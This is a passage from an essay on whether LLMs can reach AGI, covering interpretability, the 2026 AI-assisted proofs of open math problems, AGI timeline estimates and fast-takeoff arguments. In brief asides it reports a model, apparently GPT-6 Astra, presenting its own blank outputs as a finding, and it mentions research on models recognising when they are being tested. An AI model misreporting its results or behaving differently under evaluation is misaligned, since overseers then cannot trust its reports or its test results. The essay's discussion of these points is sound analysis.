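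Claude 3.5 Haiku reused at least one piece of arithmetic. Anthropic found that the units for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume number, although nothing in the text mentioned addition. This is what we'd expect from a unified representation, but one example doesn't refute the hypothesis.

If fracture turns out to be a serious problem, changing the training might reduce it. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, trains a second network to compress the first one's internal activity and rewards the first for being easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular representations. The method also helped a small transformer learn division on a clock with 97 hours. Without it, the transformer got its training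 examples right within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to get new ones right. With it, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps to get new ones right. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the method could become a new paradigm, but it keeps the network and its original training target and only adds a second target. They have not yet tried it on an LLM.

### What remains unexplained

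In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that interpretability work should be judged by whether it helps with practical safety problems. It cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which a simple method, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex ones.

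We don't know what share of a leading model's abilities depends on shortcuts. The 2025 study of Haiku found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, most of them short, and its published examples are among those successes. Most of the other networks described here are tiny or several years old. Someone who calls GPT-6 Astra a bundle of tricks, or who says it has a model of the world, can't check the claim against a list of what the network contains.

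This makes particular mistakes hard to diagnose. When Astra reported its own blank answers as a finding, it may not have represented the fact that a faulty setting can produce blanks. Or it may have done so but failed to use that information, as the taxi network failed to use its map when it lost track of its position. The first fault would support the view that something basic is missing. The second looks more like a reliability problem, which better training might reduce.

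### How to tell understanding from a bundle of heuristics

People add in more than one way too. Many adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15, see that 36 + 59 must be a bit less than 100, and combine the two, much as Haiku did. Jamie Campbell and David Graham found in 1985 that when adults get a simple multiplication problem wrong, they usually give the right answer to a related problem, which suggests that they retrieve answers from memory. If Minsky was right about the mind, we should expect people to use such a mix of methods, and heuristics in a model don't show that it lacks understanding.

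People can also fall back on a slower method that works for numbers of any length, and they can use one method to check another. They know that the same fact about quantities applies to coins, miles and chickens.

Researchers could test a model for this by finding its representation of some quantity, predicting how an edit to it would change the model's answers on very different tasks, and then making the edit. The tasks might include a sum, a story about a restaurant bill, a program that counts visitors, and a kind of task absent from training. If a single edit changed all the answers as predicted, the model would be using one representation of quantity throughout, which is a large part of what we mean when we say that a person understands numbers. If each task needed its own edit, the critics' description would fit much better. Researchers could also use the test from the orbit study to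 see whether the model learned a new task about the same quantity from a few examples.

A negative result would need careful checking. The taxi network seemed to have no coherent map when Vafa and colleagues judged it by its routes, but researchers found one inside it two years later.

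## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

An LLM that proves a theorem nobody had proved before can't have copied the proof from its training data, so mathematics is a good place to test the claim that LLMs only recombine what people have written. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems. Computers have checked the most important results, so the dispute is mostly about what the results mean.

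### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof starts from a = r + r and b = s + s and rearranges a + b into (r + s) + (r + s), so r + s is the whole number that the definition requires. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a rule or an earlier theorem, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

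Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with over two million lines of mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants proved the prime number theorem in Lean. The theorem is old, but other proofs can now use the definitions and smaller results that the participants added to the library.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless author could prove a version of a conjecture that is true only because of this convention. The kernel could also have a bug. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. For an important result, people therefore read the formal statement carefully and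 run several independent checkers.

### The results from May to October

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős thought this maximum could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution.

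A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been making progress on it, and that both projects used Lean.

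On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted) and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

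### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. In one dimension, y = 2x + 1 is such a map, and we can undo it by subtracting 1 and halving. The Jacobian of a map measures how much it stretches a very small region. If the Jacobian isn't zero at some point, different inputs close enough to that point have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs have the same output, however far apart they are, and another map of the same kind undoes the first.

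Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Anthropic's LLM Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in a different proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They add that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

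The mathematician Terence Tao explains the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. If we write u for 1 + xy, the map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Let x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy = −3/2 and u = −1/2, and the results are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
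- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also give (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three inputs share the same output, the map has no inverse. Yet a longer but routine calculation confirms that its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, and still open in two.

The idea behind the example is surprisingly familiar. Multiplying (t − 1) by (t² − 5t + 6) gives t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6. So does multiplying (t − 2) by (t² − 4t + 3), or (t − 3) by (t² − 3t + 2). Three different pairs of factors have the same product, because any of the roots 1, 2 and 3 can belong to the first factor. But if we know the pair we started from and change the product very slightly, each root moves only a little, and we can still tell which one belongs to the first factor. Multiplication is thus reversible close to any pair whose factors share no root, but not reversible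 overall. (We also need a rule to fix the scale, since doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

A counterexample also requires the inputs to fill ordinary three-dimensional space, and pairs of factors don't obviously do this. They do if we keep only the pairs whose product has one particular coefficient equal to 1. Tao checks this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

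### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson explains it by supposing that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. We would then expect about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, for primes up to any number n, this difference is at most about the square root of n times a slowly growing factor. For a million, the square root is 1,000 and the difference is about 130.

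In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's failed attempt to prove it in August. The attempt still raised the proportion of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. In October, an OpenAI paper proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line.

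On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, which he had found with Claude, and he also proved the corresponding statement for a related family of functions. The timeline in his announcement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November, so the final stage took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

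The Lean proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks also found no errors.

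Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a version in ordinary prose that ran to over 250,000 pages. Many commentators repeated the figure, which was a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's admission that he finds "big number extremely hilarious". The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour, and that he apologised.

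The Lean proof also turned out to be far longer than necessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

### Search and new ideas

These systems benefit from checking, but they couldn't find long proofs just by guessing until a checker accepts something. Aaronson observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had to be withdrawn. But a checker can only reject bad steps, not propose good ones. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^50 possible routes, far too many to try.

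The Jacobian counterexample is good evidence that Claude used something better than blind search. By Tao's formula, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian have to vanish. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust, so one would expect a solution to exist only if the problem has some hidden structure. Claude either found and used some of that structure or was extraordinarily lucky.

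In the October release, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many objects. Most of the others were general proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. But the model failed on more than nine tenths of the problems, so to some extent OpenAI was searching for problems that suited its model.

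Alpöge credits Claude with at least one striking idea in the Riemann proof. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a similar hypothesis about a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method depends on polynomials that are zero several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated this repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum of length X, an idea that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A sum of length a million, for example, would need about a thousand links.

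No checker could have proposed that length, and if his account is right, it was a new idea in the ordinary sense. Other experts have yet to confirm its importance. Those Quanta Magazine consulted could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one wrote that they took it seriously only because of the Lean proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. That expectation could be wrong, as a similar expectation was for chess, where a program could win largely by working through possible moves.

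We can't yet say how much of the work was search. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, along with short summaries of the model's attempts. To find out, an outsider would need full records, including the failures, and ideally a second run of the same model without access to Lean.

### Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the idea that AI had found it alone. He argued that Alpöge's guidance was essential, and that no human guidance would have been needed if AGI had arrived.

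He seems to be right about this proof. Quanta Magazine also thinks the proof needed its human guide, and Claude's failure in August is some evidence that asking it to prove the hypothesis was not enough. But that attempt came before the October results that Alpöge's timeline starts from, so it isn't a fair comparison. Nobody has tested what Claude would have done alone in the same six weeks.

The argument also doesn't cover the other results. Quanta Magazine says that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed this kind of expertise, and OpenAI has named no human authors on its results since May. People chose the problems and developed the mathematics that the models used, but the same is true of most doctoral students. When a supervisor suggests an approach, we don't conclude that the student can't think. Marcus has shown that, on the hardest problem of the year,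 a person still made an important choice about where to look.

Marcus also complained that the proof was "250,000 pages (hardly elegant)" and that nobody had drawn new techniques from it. He wrote this two days after the announcement, before Alpöge's correction. The shorter proof partly addresses the complaint about elegance, but we don't yet know whether the techniques are useful elsewhere.

### Success where answers can be checked

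Marcus's other argument is stronger. He says that Lean and Mathlib have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics, and compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which relied on brute force and didn't generalise to much else. He had earlier written in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed its procedure, the system behind its release might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever".

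Deep Blue isn't a very good comparison, because it could only play chess, whereas Fable 5, which produced the Jacobian counterexample, is a general LLM. One can also check the counterexample by hand, without Lean. But Marcus's prediction that AI would advance faster where answers are easy to verify has held up. The best models still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and fall short of an employee's standard in office work. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems while still struggling to plan a wedding.

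Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet weapons-grade but might get there by the same process. He adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, whereas earlier successes could be dismissed as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

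That last point is a good one. With 4,000 problems to choose from, some successes are unsurprising, but nobody picked the Riemann hypothesis because a machine had solved it. Still, one success doesn't establish what else the methods can do. Yudkowsky's claim also leaves out how long a test takes. Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts to find something that works, and can run 100 tests at once. It will finish in under two hours if each test takes a minute, but it will need 50 years if each test is a six-month medical trial. AI research lies in between, because programs are quick to test but large training runs are slow and expensive.

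Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests, since both expect AI to do best where there is a reliable test. Marcus means formal proof, which is possible in few subjects, while Yudkowsky counts any definite test, which would cover much of engineering. There is some evidence that training against a checker teaches more than how to satisfy one. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was a judgement about which approach looked promising, made before there was anything for Lean to check. It is still unknown whether such judgement carries over to subjects where nobody ever gets a definite answer.

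### Proofs that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to calling these results mathematical achievements. Mathematicians have traditionally valued a proof because others can grasp its ideas, check it for themselves and build on it. A long formal proof may make us certain that a theorem is true without allowing any of this, and they argue that such a proof lacks what mathematicians most want.

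Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, three days after the proof's release, that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide depends on thirteen steps that it doesn't prove. Aaronson says mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

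The objection doesn't apply to the Jacobian counterexample, which Tao explained within days. It may also stop applying to the Riemann proof. If someone writes a clear account next year, it will be odd to say that the original proof was empty and became an achievement only when people understood it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them. That is a reason to want explanations, as De Toffoli and Duede do, and to think the papers contain something worth explaining.

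Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics, so it has little bearing on how intelligent the machine is. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas without giving proofs his contemporaries could follow, and nobody concluded from this that he lacked intelligence.

### Stochastic parrots and genuine intelligence

Aaronson's title makes fun of people who call LLMs "stochastic parrots", as Bender and colleagues did. The results refute the label if it means that LLMs can only repeat what they have read, but a correct proof doesn't settle whether LLMs understand what they write, because Lean checks only the symbols.

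If "genuine intelligence" is judged by performance, the results are strong evidence of it. Chen and colleagues placed revolutionary science in their third and highest tier, which few people reach. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for that tier, though Claude had help. But this standard also requires breadth, and all these successes are in mathematics.

We can infer much less about learning efficiency from the results. To measure it, we would have to know how much mathematics the models trained on and how much new experience they needed for each problem. A model trained on most published mathematics starts with an advantage no human mathematician has.

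Understanding is the hardest to judge. Nobody had written the proof before, so Claude can't have looked it up, but Maudlin would still want to know how it was produced. Claude helped cut 17 million lines to 76,000, which is some evidence that it can tell the essential parts of the argument from the rest, although some of the reduction may have come from removing repetition. It would be better evidence if Claude gave an explanation that experts could follow, or used the same idea on a problem that nobody had connected with it.

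Step 3 of the argument says that more of the same won't produce genuine intelligence, so the kind of system that did the work also matters. OpenAI hasn't described the model behind its October release, so a critic could suspect that it contains a new method. That is harder to say of the Jacobian counterexample, because Fable 5 is an LLM. Marcus can point out that Lean is symbolic AI and count the Lean proofs as successes for the hybrid systems he favours. But people had Lean for years before 2026 without proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the main change was the neural network that wrote the proofs.

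## How long a new paradigm would take to arrive

Even if step 3 of the argument is right, step 4 depends on how long the new paradigm would take to arrive, and critics rarely estimate that. Rodney Brooks suggested two hundred years or more, but he based that on a single comparison with gravitational waves.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Critics of scaling often cite a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered all current approaches, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, referred only to language models.

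About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of the sample were students. Respondents could skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on robots and other machines with bodies. If a third of respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 120 people who were interested enough in the topic to choose it. AAAI warns of this self-selection bias in its chapter on robots.

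The answers on reasoning suggest what respondents thought was missing. Nearly 62% of those who answered estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. In the mathematical results of 2026, neural networks wrote the proofs, although symbolic checkers were important, so many of these respondents probably underestimated what networks could do.

The survey gives little support to step 4, because the question about scaling didn't ask about dates. Someone who thinks scaling will fail can still expect a successor in three years, and someone who expects AGI from a transformer with one more stage of training could also have answered "unlikely".

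*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) expected AGI, as of April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

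These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives the experts roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so they reach even odds in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The forecasts are the best support for step 4 in any survey mentioned here, since they put AGI decades away. But the definition of AGI is very demanding. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail to meet it if there were one occupation the system couldn't do. The panel's short-term forecasts also look too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, when the record was 1.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before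 the survey closed.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and reports that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models, also moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

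### Estimating the wait from the age of LLMs

Unlike these forecasts, Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten separately estimates how long a new paradigm would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects something equally revolutionary to appear in about nine more years.

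The rule follows from one assumption, which is that we are looking at the present approach at a random moment in its reign. The share of the reign that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the approach has lasted a years. A successor will arrive within t more years only if the whole reign lasts at most a + t years, which means that at least a/(a + t) of it has already passed. The probability of this is

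1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

With a = 9, the chance of a successor to the transformer is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For a change as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a change of either size should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about as soon as people who think LLMs alone are enough expect it. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the transformer's successor will take more than 81 years.

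A serious weakness of this method is that the answer depends on when we start the clock.

| The clock starts with | Years so far | Chance of a comparable change within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 71% | 91% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 36% | 69% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 24% | 56% |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 40 | 11% | 33% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because larger changes should take longer. Someone who wants to keep deep learning and replace only the LLM can use the row for the transformer. But 1986 and 2010 are both defensible dates for the start of deep learning, and choosing 1986 cuts the five-year estimate by more than half.

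We could also apply the formula to the search for machine intelligence itself, which has gone on for about 70 years. That gives a 7% chance of success within five years and a 26% chance of a wait of more than two hundred, so Brooks's suggestion no longer looks eccentric. If we count from the transformer instead, the chance of waiting that long is only 4%. The formula uses only the age of whatever we choose to time, so we can't use it to decide which choice is right.

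The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is doubtful too. People ask what will replace an approach when it has become famous or seems to be stalling, and either could happen at a typical point in its period of dominance or near the end. A shift may also be recognized only in hindsight. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better network for translation, and few people at the time would have counted it as a new paradigm. The next paradigm could likewise already have been published. Lists of past shifts also leave out changes that seemed just as important at the time and then failed, as expert systems did.

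Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast. His reply is plausible, but his list of six entries is too short to confirm it.

### What "at least one" costs

Alexander's calculation is about the next shift, whereas critics usually say that AI needs at least one. The difference matters a great deal over short periods. As an illustration, suppose that shifts occur at random, at a steady average rate of one every eight years. The expected number in five years is 5/8, or 0.625. The usual formula for random events of this kind, the Poisson distribution, gives these probabilities:

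- no shift: e^(−0.625), or about 54%
- exactly one: 0.625 × e^(−0.625), or about 33%
- two or more: the remaining 13%

So there is a 46% chance of at least one shift within five years, but only a 13% chance of at least two. Over twenty years the figures are 92% and 71%. If AGI needs two more shifts, it probably won't arrive by 2031, but it could easily arrive by the late 2040s.

The rate of one shift every eight years is made up, and Alexander's list isn't enough to determine the true rate. The last four entries on the list, from 2010 to 2024, are a little under five years apart on average, which would give a 66% chance of at least one shift within five years. Including the 1967 entry raises the average gap to about 14 years and lowers the chance to 30%.

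The next shift may also not supply every missing ability. LeCun, Sutton and Chollet each want something different, and a machine that satisfied LeCun by planning with a world model might still be unable to learn on the job. The 46% figure is therefore too high for any particular missing ability. But different laboratories are working on these problems at the same time, so two shifts could come close together.

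### From invention to use

Backpropagation took about twenty-five years to be widely adopted, and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If the next approach is adopted as slowly, step 4 is more plausible than the calculations so far suggest.

Alexander expects a shorter wait, because companies have already scaled up. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a very large model. The long delay before 2012 mostly supports him, since researchers were largely waiting for data and faster chips.

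However, existing chips will help only approaches that suit them, as the transformer did. A method that has to work through its experience in order might gain much less. If it needs a year of experience in the real world, as Sutton's ideal agent might, more computers won't shorten that year. Money doesn't guarantee speed either. LeCun's well-funded AMI Labs was still in a research phase in September.

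Companies must also want to try something new. Alexander argues that they won't take the risk while LLMs keep improving, but that if scaling stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion" while they test proposals they already have. That estimate holds only if one of those proposals is good enough. If he is right about the companies, the success of LLMs could delay whatever replaces them, which is close to Chollet's complaint that OpenAI set the field back.

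### Whether AI will speed up the search

Alexander also expects progress to accelerate once AI systems can contribute to research, and they have begun to. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

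OpenAI published newer figures in November, in a sequel called *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers use the agents heavily, with bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

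Even large gains like these may shorten the wait only moderately. If agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would still take as long as before. Research would then go 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast, and a wait of eight years would shrink to a little over four. The real gain would be smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments take time to run.

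OpenAI's own data show signs of such a limit. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that the company's researchers increased their use of agents about tenfold from July, and code per person also rose steeply, but experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may also become a tighter limit.

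Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal data with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. One forecast implied that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that OpenAI's data support a length of only about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. The comparison probably makes the agents look worse than they are, because real research requests are often vague and some may be impossible for anyone. But a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a long time horizon on a benchmark can do research alone for a day. Anthropic's internal data give more support for acceleration. Naam reports that METR examined them and found that the company's models were speeding up AI progress, though Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

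A new paradigm depends more on the type of work done than on the total amount. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. An agent that writes code faster will mostly help researchers pursue ideas they already have. That could still matter, because most of the ideas behind past shifts were old, and agents could cheaply build and test hundreds of neglected proposals. But small tests can make good ideas look bad, as happened with LeCun's ten-layer network.

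### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts step 3 and thinks it makes the situation more dangerous. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that LLMs, whatever developers add to them, will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People can do this, so some method of learning makes it possible. Byrnes thinks the method is fairly simple, because the brain's design has to fit in the genome, and the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. In his view, the key is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random.

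Byrnes expects someone to discover this method in "probably 5 to 25 years", but stresses that nobody knows. He argues that five years can be enough because the field went from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. His estimate puts a lower probability on the next five years than Lindy's Law, which gives a 36% chance of a successor to the transformer in that time, but a higher probability on the next 25 years as a whole.

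Once the new approach starts to do anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that training an AI with human abilities would require a single gaming graphics chip. He argues that LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which gives quick results but makes it hard to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching human level would be most of the work, and going further would take little more than extra training.

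The brain is good evidence that a better way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon, because a method can be short to write down and still very hard to discover. One reader argues in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core method, so if LLMs fail there is no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years. Another replies that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the search. A training run that uses roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Even this reader thinks these considerations alone justify no more than about a 25% chance of a better paradigm within ten years.

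The claim about speed is more doubtful. A long comment on the essay argues that an early, inefficient version of the new method would come first, and that people would combine it with LLMs and run it on huge clusters of chips well before anyone could train a superintelligence on one. It adds that the core of an LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching today's models took years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to progress from ordinary human play to beating champions. These precedents suggest a slower transition than Byrnes expects, though none involved a method as efficient as the one he has in mind.

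Byrnes considered the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He replied that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that many elegant proofs took a long time to find. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, but the example still shows that an important idea can escape experts for well over a century. Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine, in the hunt for the next paradigm. Claude did more than a search engine does when it contributed a central idea to the Riemann proof. If LLMs can make similar contributions to the theory of learning, they could help the next paradigm arrive sooner, even if Byrnes is right that they will never become AGI themselves.
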